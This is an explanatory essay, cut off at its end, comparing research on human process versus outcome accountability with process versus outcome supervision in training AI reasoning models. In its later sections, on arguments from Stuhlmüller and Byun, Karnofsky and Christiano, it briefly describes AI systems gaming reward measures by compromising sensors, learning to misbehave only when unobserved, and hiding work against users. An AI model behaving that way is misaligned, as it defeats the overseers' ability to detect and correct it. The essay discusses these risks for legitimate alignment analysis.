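# What Research on Human Accountability Implies for Supervising AI Reasoning

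## Holding people to account and training models to reason

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to answer to others for what one does. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break it into questions about who answers to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Psychologists and organization researchers have studied the "for what" question for decades by comparing people who must answer for how they decide with people who must answer for how things turn out. AI developers now face a similar choice. When a language model works through a problem in writing before giving an answer, whoever trains it can score the reasoning, the answer or both. How far the research on people applies to that choice depends on what the two situations have in common.

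### A doctor, a protocol and a recovery

A hospital can hold a doctor who treats pneumonia accountable in three ways. Under process accountability, people expect to have to justify how they reached a judgment, whatever its result. A reviewer might read the case notes and check whether the doctor ordered the tests and chose the antibiotic that the treatment protocol recommends. The doctor can pass this review even if the patient dies. Under outcome accountability, people expect others to judge only their results, whatever their method. The hospital might ignore the notes and count recoveries, so a careless doctor with lucky patients would do well. Under hybrid accountability, the hospital gives some weight to both process and outcome.

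Medicine has long debated whether to judge care by its process or its outcomes. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), a review first published in 1966, treated outcomes as the ultimate test of care but advised caution, because much besides treatment affects recovery, some results take decades to show, and a bad result does not locate the fault. Judging the process avoids these problems, but somebody must first specify what good care is, and the ratings are less stable and less final. Both kinds of measure are in everyday use. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, lists blood sugar testing among people with diabetes as a process measure and deaths from surgery as an outcome measure. According to *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (Lovaglio, 2012), outcomes become less informative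 and process measures more useful as attention narrows from a health system to a single doctor. A process measure also makes the remedy clear (give the treatment more often), which a high death rate does not.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe process accountability as ranging from tight to loose. At the tight end, rules prescribe every step of the job, as on an assembly line. At the loose end are many laboratory experiments, in which people know that someone will examine their reasons but have almost no idea what that person wants to hear. For their own study of forecasters, they chose a middle position, using guidelines they compare to the best-practice advice trainee physicians get for diagnosing new patients.

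Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real systems mix process and outcome accountability and shift the weights with the task. A hybrid can also set limits that good outcomes can't offset, instead of averaging the two. Tetlock and Mellers point to investment firms that reward returns only within limits on risk, so a trader can lose the job for making "too much money" in a forbidden way.

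### How a model learns to reason

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. The program produces text by picking one fragment after another.

Training for reasoning starts with such a model and a stock of questions whose answers the trainer already has. Given a question, the model writes a chain of thought (the reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer) and then a final answer. In the arrangement that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, special markers enclose the reasoning and the final answer, so that a program can pull out the answer and compare it with the reference. The comparison yields a number, the reward. A training algorithm then changes the parameters so that high-scoring text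 becomes likelier. The general name for this is reinforcement learning. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives a simple version of the update, which amounts to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is everything the model wrote in reply, $\theta$ is the model's current parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that reply given the question. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the reply more likely. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same question. The update makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

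Suppose four attempts at one question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. A common method subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5. This gives the attempts weights of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four had received 1, every weight would be zero and the rewards would not change the model's parameters.

Training repeats this procedure many times. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model on grade-school word problems for 580 rounds, with 64 questions per round and five attempts at each question, for a total of about 186,000 scored solutions.

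### Two formulas for the reward

Outcome supervision means training a model with a score for its final answer only:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Process supervision means training it with scores for the individual steps of its reasoning. If a solution has $T$ steps and step $t$ earns the score $r_t$, then

$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

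A small problem shows how far apart these can be. A flower bed measures 3 metres by 6. Edging costs 2 dollars a metre and delivery costs 5 dollars. What is the total cost of edging the bed all the way round? Suppose a model writes:

1. The edging must be 3 × 6 = 18 metres long.
2. At 2 dollars a metre, that costs 18 × 2 = 36 dollars.
3. With delivery, the total is 36 + 5 = 41 dollars.

Step 1 is wrong because it computes the area of the bed, when the question needs the perimeter, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6. Both happen to be 18 for this bed, so the final answer, 41, is correct. The outcome reward is therefore 1 out of 1. With one point for each sound step, the process reward is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 out of 3. The solution has an error in its reasoning trace but not in its final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) count these two kinds of error separately in *Solving math word problems with process-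 and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison of the two training methods.

If the bed is 4 metres by 6 instead, the same mistaken method gives 24 metres of edging rather than 20, and a total of 53 dollars rather than 45. The outcome reward drops to 0 because the method no longer gives the right answer by luck. The process reward is still 2, provided the evaluator judges steps 2 and 3 only on whether they follow from what came before. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checking solutions in mathematics and engineering, uses the phrase "lucky guess" for correct answers that rest on flawed logic, and notes that the mainstream practice of scoring final answers rewards them.

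The process formula doesn't specify what counts as a correct step, so someone has to decide. Palandye and colleagues use a program that awards a point for each step that matches the corresponding calculation in a reference solution. The reward is the share of correct steps (two thirds for the flower bed), with a penalty for solutions that run much longer than the reference. This is process accountability near the tight end of the range. A sound solution by another route could lose points. A checker that compared only the resulting numbers would also pass step 1 for the 3-by-6 bed, because the step's result, 18, matches the reference.

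In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers read solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This test is looser, since any correct and reasonable step could pass. The researchers then used the labels to train a process reward model, a second model that predicts how likely each step is to be correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95 multiply to about 0.09, but add up to 2.0 out of 3.

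Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions. Their result therefore shows how well the reward model grades solutions, but not what happens to a model trained on its scores. This is easy to miss because OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

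Adding up the step labels also loses information. The labels show that the mistake in the flower-bed solution is in step 1, but if the training algorithm receives only their total, 2, it treats all three steps alike. Training can still make the mistaken step rarer over many comparisons between attempts, because an attempt with a sound first step scores 3. Such comparisons don't help with the outcome reward, which gives both attempts a score of 1.

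A hybrid reward puts a weight $\lambda$ on the process score and $1-\lambda$ on the outcome score. If the weights are equal and the process score is Palandye and colleagues' share of correct steps, the solution earns about 0.83 for the lucky bed and 0.33 for the unlucky one.

### What corresponds to what

Tetlock and Mellers' questions are one way to compare the two situations. In both columns, "evaluator" means whoever or whatever scores the work.

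| | Doctor under review | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The doctor | The model |
| To whom | Evaluator: a senior colleague or review board | Rater: a person, an answer-checking program, a reward model or another AI model |
| With what account | Justification: case notes and explanations | Chain of thought |
| For what | Following the protocol, recoveries, or both | Sound steps, a correct answer, or both |
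| With what consequence | Appraisal: praise, promotion, dismissal | Reward, which changes the parameters |

The entries in each row play the same role, but this is only weak evidence that they have the same effect. A doctor knows about an appraisal beforehand and can prepare for it, whereas the reward formula is applied to text the model has already written and changes the parameters that produce later text. The comparison between justification and chain of thought is even weaker. Donabedian asked whether medical auditors were rating the care or only the record of it. One study in his review separated low ratings that poor note-keeping could explain from those it could not, and found that hospitals with many of one kind tended to have many of the other. The notes were therefore a usable guide to the care, at least in those hospitals. Researchers would need to test models before assuming that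 a chain of thought is a usable guide to a model's reasoning.

### When a finding about people carries over

This report treats a human finding as transferable to a new setting only if the mechanism that produced it is also present there. The hard part of applying this test is often identifying the mechanism.

Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability, and Patil and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including stress. People who answer for results alone may become so anxious that they think less flexibly, while those who answer for their procedure feel safe as long as they can defend it. Neither reward formula has a term for anxiety. A model that has learned from human writing might imitate the writing of anxious people, but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

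Another possible explanation is that process accountability guides people by directing their attention to how to do the task. Chang and colleagues quote a comparison between demanding only results and shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Step scores provide similar guidance in training because they show where a solution went wrong, which a verdict on the answer does not. Some of that information is lost, though, if the update uses only the total score.

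In many of the experiments, people under process accountability expected an interview about their thinking, while some of those under outcome accountability met no interviewer and only received a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues suspect that the interview made people feel like valued contributors, which would have helped them whatever the interviewer asked about. The reward used to train a model is a number and doesn't convey that kind of respect.

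So the same finding gives some reason to expect step scores to help a model if guidance produced it, but none if respect did. Failing the test means that the experiments on people are no evidence either way about how a model will behave, so the case has to rest on experiments with models. A model could still behave as people do, but for a different reason. Passing the test leaves the size of the effect unknown.

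All of this treats the model as the accountable party. Human research can also apply to the evaluator, and much more easily, because the evaluator may still be human. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues used ordinary human judgment, with its biases, so for them the only question is whether grading a model's reasoning resembles the grading that psychologists have studied. Donabedian had already warned that when an expert watches a doctor at work, the expert's own criteria influence what the expert sees, not just the judgment that follows. A labeller who knows that 41 is the right answer might well read "3 × 6 = 18" more charitably than one who does not.

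A reward model or AI judge that replaces a human evaluator can still pick up human bias from the labels or text it learned from, but whether it has done so needs checking case by case. A program that compares numbers doesn't have these biases, but it makes other mistakes. Bista notes that it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

A bias in the scores, whatever its source, also affects what the model learns. If raters favour steps that sound confident, those steps earn more reward and the update makes the model more likely to produce them. This does not require the model to respond to being judged as a person would. Research on how people grade can therefore help predict what a model will learn, even where research on how people behave under accountability does not apply.

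## What experiments found when people answered for process, results or both

A review led by Aleksovska (2019) covers 266 experiments on accountability, from 211 studies. Experimenters who compare process with outcome accountability create process accountability in much the same way, by telling people beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached their judgments. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, distinguishes two versions of outcome accountability. In the first, people have to explain the result. Negotiators in one such study wrote a report on the deal they had reached and whether it was acceptable for their company. In the second, people explain nothing and are evaluated only on how good the result is. An experiment that uses the second version changes two things at once, because its groups differ both in what they answer for and in whether they have to explain themselves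 at all.

### Sunk costs and calibration

In 1992 Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to abandon a losing course of action. People who have backed a failing project often put more into it to try to recover sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and cannot get back. Simonson and Staw found that people who had to answer for their decision strategy became less committed to the losing course, while people who had to answer for the outcome tended to become more committed.

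The finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, the entry for this study in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. The team wanted to test how the two kinds of accountability work in combination. In their first experiment, they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found no effect in a second experiment with a stronger manipulation and more participants.

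Schulz-Hardt also helped study loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, in a similar project. An earlier experiment had suggested that accountability reduces loss aversion. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments to find out which kind of accountability was responsible, and neither kind had any effect (*Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*). These null results come from overlapping teams, and other tasks or stronger forms of accountability might still produce an effect. But the sunk-cost result is now too uncertain to support an argument about anything else, including how to train a model. Sluga, who mentions the failed replication, leaves open whether the effects of process and outcome accountability are robust or depend on conditions that researchers don't yet understand well.

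The other often-cited early study is Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). Participants judged other people's attitudes and gave probabilities for their judgments. The process group expected an interview, while the outcome group could only earn a bonus. Patil and colleagues list the study among the successes of process accountability, because it made people's probabilities better calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events a person calls 70% likely occur.

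Calibration is only one part of accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts, shows how the parts fit together. For one question it is

$$B = \sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to option $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that option happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives option A 75% and option B 25%, and A happens. The score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If B happens instead, it is 1.125. Someone who says 50–50 scores 0.5 either way.

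Over many two-option questions, the average score breaks down into three terms:

$$\overline{B} = 2\,(C - D + U)$$

$C$ is calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. $D$ is discrimination, which is large when the forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happened from the ones that didn't. $U$ depends only on how common the events are, so the forecaster can't change it.

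If five of ten yes-or-no questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% for all ten is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will. The average score is 0.5. A second forecaster says 80% for the five that turn out yes and 60% for the other five. This forecaster's calibration is poor, since the events given 60% never happen, but the discrimination is perfect. With $C$ = 0.20, $D$ = 0.25 and $U$ = 0.25, the average score is 0.40, which is better.

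Better calibration need not make judgments more accurate overall, and in this case it apparently didn't. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability improved only calibration in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment and only discrimination in their second, without a gain in overall accuracy. They also note that process-accountable people used irrelevant information more often.

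### Cues that add up and cues that interact

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) provides better evidence for process accountability, but with a restriction. In the first study, 131 students learned to predict how popular different mobile phones were with elderly customers. The eight phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and each student saw every phone 15 times. After each prediction, the student learned the phone's actual popularity.

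The researchers told the process group that an interviewer would ask them to justify how they made their predictions and that their evaluation would depend on the quality of that justification. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count. Everyone signed a form allowing the researchers to show their evaluation score to other participants and instructors.

Half the students worked with popularity scores in which each feature had its own separate effect. The other half worked with scores in which the effect of a feature depended on the other two. Apart from some random variation, the formulas were

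$$P_{\text{add}} = 1 + 3c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3$$

$$P_{\text{int}} = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,(P_{\text{add}} - 4)^2$$

Each $c$ is 1 or 0, for instance 1 for a red phone and 0 for a blue one. Under the first formula, a phone with only the first feature scores 4 and a phone with all three scores 7. Under the second, the same phones score 7 and 1. Another difficulty with the second formula is that each feature has an effect of exactly zero when averaged over all the phones, so a student who compares red phones with blue ones will find no difference in their average scores.

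People held accountable for their process made smaller errors than people held accountable for outcomes when the effects of the features added up. When the features interacted, the two groups did not differ significantly. A second study, with 87 students, found the same pattern. In its additive task, the process group's average error was 2.46 on a popularity scale from 0 to 10, about a tenth smaller than the outcome group's 2.73.

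De Langhe and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to make such a judgment. One is to work out what each feature is worth and add up the values, and the other is to remember similar phones and how popular they were. They argue that having to justify one's process encourages adding up values but does not affect the use of memory. Adding up values works well for the first formula and is useless for the second.

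Other results fit this account. In the second study, process accountability helped students who scored low on a test of analytical reasoning but made no difference to high scorers, who presumably looked for the rule anyway. In the third, which used only an additive task, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formal model of each method to the students' predictions. They report that more consistent use of the adding method explained the gain in accuracy, and that process accountability produced this consistency in students who scored low on a scale of rational thinking.

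When the features of a task interacted, process accountability lost its advantage, but outcome accountability did not gain one. De Langhe and colleagues claim only that the advantage of process accountability "does not generalize" to such tasks. Patil and colleagues later misreported this result, writing that outcome accountability "increased performance" on them. The original studies therefore do not support the argument that complex problems call for scoring by results.

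These studies also had no group free of accountability, so process accountability may have improved people's judgments, or outcome accountability may have made them worse. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how toxic various cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined by multiplication, so this was an interacting task. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments in writing, without knowing in advance which ones, clearly enough that a stranger could reach the same estimate. The better the stranger did, the higher the writer's chance of winning a 50-euro voucher. A second group only stated how much toxin each feature contributed, which tested whether putting a judgment into words has an effect of its own. A third group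 did neither.

The three groups learned equally well, made similar errors on new bugs and did not differ in their methods. Process accountability also made no difference in a second experiment with 110 people, where the features simply added up, a condition that should have favoured it. On the new bugs, the data were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. People became a little less confident right after writing a justification, and the quality of what they wrote was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

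From this and a few older null results, Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because outcome accountability makes people do worse. An experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) fits this suggestion. Participants guessed from a student's grades in three courses whether the student had graduated with honours. The experimenters gave them a simple rule, to say yes if at least two of the grades were As, and told them that it would be right 70% of the time. People who were held accountable for their accuracy departed from the rule more often and did worse than people who were not. Patil and colleagues see a possible benefit, since pressure for results can also make people search for better methods when the established ones are inadequate, but in this task the search made them less accurate.

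The suggestion needs some caution because Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy on every judgment, including the people who had to justify themselves. Their experiments therefore came closer to comparing a hybrid of process and outcome accountability with outcome accountability alone than to comparing process accountability with no accountability. Twenty justifications in 250 trials may also have been too few to change anyone's habits.

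Still, the answer affects which findings apply to models. Step scores can guide a model much as process accountability may guide people. But if the experiments mostly show that people do worse when only results count, they are a reason to prefer step scores only if training on answers harms models in the same way.

### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

In 1999 Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the existing experiments and set out the conditions under which accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically. People should learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know the audience's views. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgments rather than about a particular conclusion. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock gave a shorter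 version and added that people need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have said or done before. Tetlock calls this combination "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience."

According to Sluga, the reasoning behind these conditions starts from the assumption that people want approval and would rather not do more mental work than they have to. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to win approval is to agree. Tetlock showed this in an early experiment in which people took positions on controversial social issues. When they knew the audience's view, they moved towards it. When they did not, the thoughts they wrote down in private were more complex and covered more sides of the issue.

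This happens outside the laboratory too. Managers who have to answer to the employees they rate know what those employees would like to hear, and tend to rate them too high. Sluga suggests making managers answer to a second audience that wants something different, such as a committee that compares ratings across the organization.

The timing matters because people can use their reasoning to form an opinion or to protect one they already have. In another of Tetlock's experiments, accountability reduced the excessive influence of whatever information came first, but only when people learned of it before seeing any of the evidence. Asking people to explain themselves after they have committed to a position can make them defend it more stubbornly. Fox and Staw found this in a business simulation, where people stuck to a failing policy most strongly when their job was insecure and their audience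 sceptical.

On legitimacy, Patil and colleagues cite substantial research showing that people react badly to supervision that treats them as lazy or incompetent. Small differences in wording can matter, and experimenters have not always paid attention to whether they made a polite request ("We ask that you explain") or a demand ("you will be required to explain").

Almost all the successful experiments on process accountability meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, so it is hard to know whether they would have worked without them. Patil and colleagues find this especially troubling for the condition that the evaluator's views are unknown. The process group usually has to guess what the evaluator wants, whereas the outcome group often knows the standard quite precisely, because the experimenter has told them to expect a comparison with a statistical model's predictions or experts' judgments.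 Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from not knowing what the evaluator wants. When people don't know this, they look for reasoning that would satisfy almost anyone, which tends to make them systematic and fair to both sides. Organizations usually have written procedures and official best practices, so people there can satisfy the evaluator by conforming, even if the procedure is a poor one.

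Sluga is less concerned about the artificial set-up. If an unusual form of accountability works in the laboratory, an organization could try it, and its difference from current practice is then a reason to study it. Sluga adds that this holds only for arrangements an organization could adopt. It may be hard to keep an evaluator's preferences hidden for long, since people soon notice what earns praise.

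Chang and colleagues raise three more objections to the laboratory evidence. Most experiments lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn from their results. The tasks were stable and involved little luck. And the experimenters knew the right answers and the best way of reaching them. These conditions favour process accountability, or at least hide its possible flaws.

### A forecasting tournament with three kinds of score

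To get around these limits, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment within a geopolitical forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It lasted from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants were mostly American and highly educated, and 39% had taken part the year before. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date, and could change their probabilities until a question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams.

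Participants in the main comparison all took the same 90-minute training course, which included advice to find out how often similar events had happened, update forecasts as news came in and review past mistakes. The researchers then assigned them at random to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. They told the outcome group to aim for accuracy using any method. The process group would receive a score for the quality of their forecasting process, and bad luck on a question could not lower that score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process each made up half the score.

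The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves. For the first half, the researchers went back to three earlier years of the competition and looked for behaviours that went along with accuracy. A regression method that discards weak predictors left them with four:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links each written justification contained
- how often the person clicked on news stories within the forecasting site
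- how many analytical comments the person wrote

These counted equally. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviours went into it.

Other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the participants, supplied the second half. They read each written justification without seeing the author's name or probability, and rated it from one to five according to how useful it was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each justification. The researchers corrected for unusually harsh or lenient raters.

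This was a serious attempt at measuring good process, with three years of data behind it. The process group nevertheless did worst. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and computed the Brier score of the average:

| Group | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Process | .33 |
| Hybrid | .30 |
| Outcome | .28 |

On a question with two options, a person who gives 63% to the option that happens scores .28, and one who gives 59% scores .33. This gap is modest, but it was statistically significant, and so was the gap between process and hybrid accountability. Among individual forecasters, the difference between process and outcome accountability was smaller and appeared in the Brier score but not in a second measure that used plain distances instead of squared ones. Individual hybrid forecasters did about as well as those who answered for outcomes alone.

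Chang and colleagues had expected the process group to lead at first, while the guidelines protected them from beginners' mistakes, and to fall behind later. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead on the later ones, as expected. Chang and colleagues favour the explanation that people can learn things from results that no guidelines have captured yet, and that those who answer for results have more freedom and more reason to learn them.

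Another explanation is that the outcome group received more frequent feedback, which helps people learn whatever the score measures. It received an accuracy score whenever one of its questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received its score once a month, and for the first three months the part based on ratings consisted of examples of good justifications. Its members could see how their questions had turned out, but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the type of accountability, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed feedback might have improved the process group's results.

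The guidelines do not seem to have been at fault, because in all three groups, people who reported using them more made better forecasts. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. A likely reason is that the earlier link between these habits and accuracy was only a correlation. People who voluntarily click on many news stories may also be curious and careful in other ways, and rewarding clicks would not make other people curious. The tournament did not directly test this explanation, but relying on such correlations is a problem for any process score based on the habits of past successes.

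A separate set of forecasters, who received no feedback on process or accuracy, had an average score of .41, against .28 for outcome accountability. Chang and colleagues conclude that accountability helps, and that outcome accountability helps about twice as much as process accountability. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion because they did not assign people to the no-feedback group at random. Its members joined through press coverage of the competition, met fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform and received no training. The lack of training probably does not explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes scored .27, about the same as trained ones, but the other differences might. The ranking of the three main groups does not depend on this comparison.

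The process group did come out ahead in explaining their forecasts to others. Raters who read one of their comments changed a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group's comments and 8.2% for the outcome group's. Part of this advantage was to be expected, because half the process score depended on how useful raters found the comments. Of the changes, 85% made the rater's forecast more accurate, but the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the comment.

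## Arguments for process supervision that draw on human institutions

The best-known early arguments for supervising how AI systems reason, most of them from 2022 and 2023, draw on familiar practices, such as checking a design before building it or learning a skill from a coach, rather than on these experiments. They predate the later success of training on final answers, and they were motivated at least as much by safety as by performance.

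### A telescope, a program and some stone tools

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought place machine-learning systems on a range from process-based to outcome-based. At the process end, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. At the outcome end, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final result. An example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Training adjusted all its parts together to choose winning moves. One part predicts how a move will change the position, but nothing required it to represent the game in a form a person could follow. Stuhlmüller and Byun's term "process-based" is broader than process supervision because it describes how people build a system as well as how they train it.

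Their case for the process end starts from trust:

1. For many tasks, people trust a result because they understand the pieces of work and how they fit together. They don't need to have seen the results of very similar work.
2. For tasks such as forecasting decades ahead or making policy, collecting results is somewhere between expensive and impossible.
3. People can break these long tasks into short ones that each make sense on their own, and can then demonstrate or judge the short ones.
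4. So developers should build AI for such tasks out of short, understandable steps and supervise the steps.

Three examples support the claim about trust. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and the plan for unfolding it were well understood. Programmers expect an algorithm to do what they intend because they have reasoned about each function and line. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the layer of sediment around them, and date the layer by its iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field from when the layer formed.

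But these people also rely on results. Engineers chilled the telescope in a vacuum chamber, shook it and practised unfolding its sunshield before launch, and they understand a module well largely because somebody has tested it or others like it. Programmers run their programs. Geologists could use magnetic field reversals as a calendar only after dating many of them by other methods. In each case, people can justify trusting a new combination by reasoning about it because a long record of results gives them grounds to trust the parts and the rules of reasoning.

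Stuhlmüller and Byun's wording allows for this, because it excludes only results from very similar tasks. But their conclusion has to hold for tasks where people have few results of any kind, and so have had little chance to learn which ways of reasoning work. Their sample procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements is to search for papers, keep only randomized trials (or analyses that combine them) that have a tolerable risk of bias and studied similar people, and summarize what is left. Medical researchers learned to prefer randomized trials because other kinds of study had misled them. People have no comparable experience with procedures for predicting what a policy will do in thirty years.

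US intelligence analysis is a closer match for the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun have in mind, and it leans towards process. Tetlock and Mellers list the official standards of 2007, which cover whether analysts describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue logically. Accuracy comes last, with the caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish. The caveat is reasonable, because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. And if someone in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five, it isn't obvious whether to mark that forecast wrong or praise it for beating the expert consensus.

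All of this supports the premise that results are hard to obtain. Tetlock and Mellers still recommend that agencies run cheap competitions to measure accuracy, because nobody knows how far analysts are from the best achievable forecasts, and a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration. Chang and colleagues ran a tournament of this kind, and the group scored on process did worst. So in the human institution most like Ought's intended use, experts on accountability wanted more attention to results.

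Stuhlmüller and Byun also make a "safety by construction" argument about gaming, based on the human practice of building from parts with known jobs. They argue that any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and that a capable enough system trained to raise the measure will eventually do so by whatever route is easiest, including compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Training never rewards those routes if people understand the role of each part of the system and chose the part because of an argument that it would fill that role.

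The argument is weakest on whether AI systems can have such parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the numbers in each layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. They also describe the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", since researchers in vision and language replaced structured systems with systems trained as a whole. They expect most systems to end up somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. WebGPT, for example, answers questions by searching the web and then condensing what it finds, and a person can follow these separate stages. But it learns which searches to make from ratings of the final answer. They think mostly process-based systems with a little outcome-based training would probably be safe enough.

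### Plans that people can follow

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a company on the verge of building AI powerful enough to transform society. Someone asks the system for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. The system could return code that nobody can follow and detailed instructions for factory workers, and justify them only by saying that "when I have said things like this in the past, I have been correct." Or it could explain the engineering well enough for a team of people to work out the rest themselves. Karnofsky calls the second kind of work legible and wants developers to train for it.

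People sometimes accept the first kind of assurance. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for generations without a good account of how they work, because patients went to sleep and woke up again. An anaesthetic also cannot behave differently because someone is running a trial. Karnofsky wants more from an AI system because its record may be misleading. If developers penalize bad behaviour whenever they catch it and trust the system once they stop catching it, they may be training it to misbehave only when it can avoid being caught.

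Karnofsky treats process-based training as a related but separate idea. The developer asks the system for a plan that looks good to people and rewards it for the plan itself, rarely or never for how well the plan works. The argument is that a system rewarded for results gains from anything that improves them, including interference with the world that its evaluators don't notice. If it is rewarded for a plan instead, it gains only from what affects the person reading the plan, which is much simpler to monitor. Rewarding plans therefore removes a major incentive for dangerous behaviour.

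City officials do something similar when they approve a building's drawings before construction starts, but they also send inspectors to the site. Karnofsky's own example of training a model to write code has the same two stages, with people judging whether the code looks good before they run it and whether it works afterwards. Results can also influence approval more slowly, since people who approve plans learn from how earlier ones turned out. This weakens the argument less than inspections and tests do, because it changes people's standards for the next plan without rewarding the system for whatever made the last one succeed.

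Much of this thinking goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Stuhlmüller and Byun thank Christiano for discussions, along with Jon Uesato, who worked on the early comparison of process- and outcome-based feedback for word problems. Karnofsky based the essay largely on conversations with Christiano and two others. Christiano had earlier proposed "approval-directed" agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. An agent of the usual kind picks the action $a$ with the best expected consequences, and an approval-directed agent picks the one with the best expected rating:

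$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[V(\text{consequences of } a)] \qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[A(a)]$$

$V$ is the value the agent places on what happens, and $A(a)$ is the rating a human overseer would give the action after thinking about it at length. In chess, the first agent plays the move most likely to win, even if no person can see why. The second plays the move the overseer would rate highest, so its play is limited by the overseer's ability as well as its own.

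Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the resulting mistakes to be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide it, whereas an agent with an inattentive overseer does careless work. Oversight could also start with a person supervising a weak system, with the overseer becoming more capable as the agent does.

The corresponding human practice is asking a superior to sign off, which has a familiar drawback when the superior can't understand the proposal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, which means judging results again. Or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

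### A coach and a teacher

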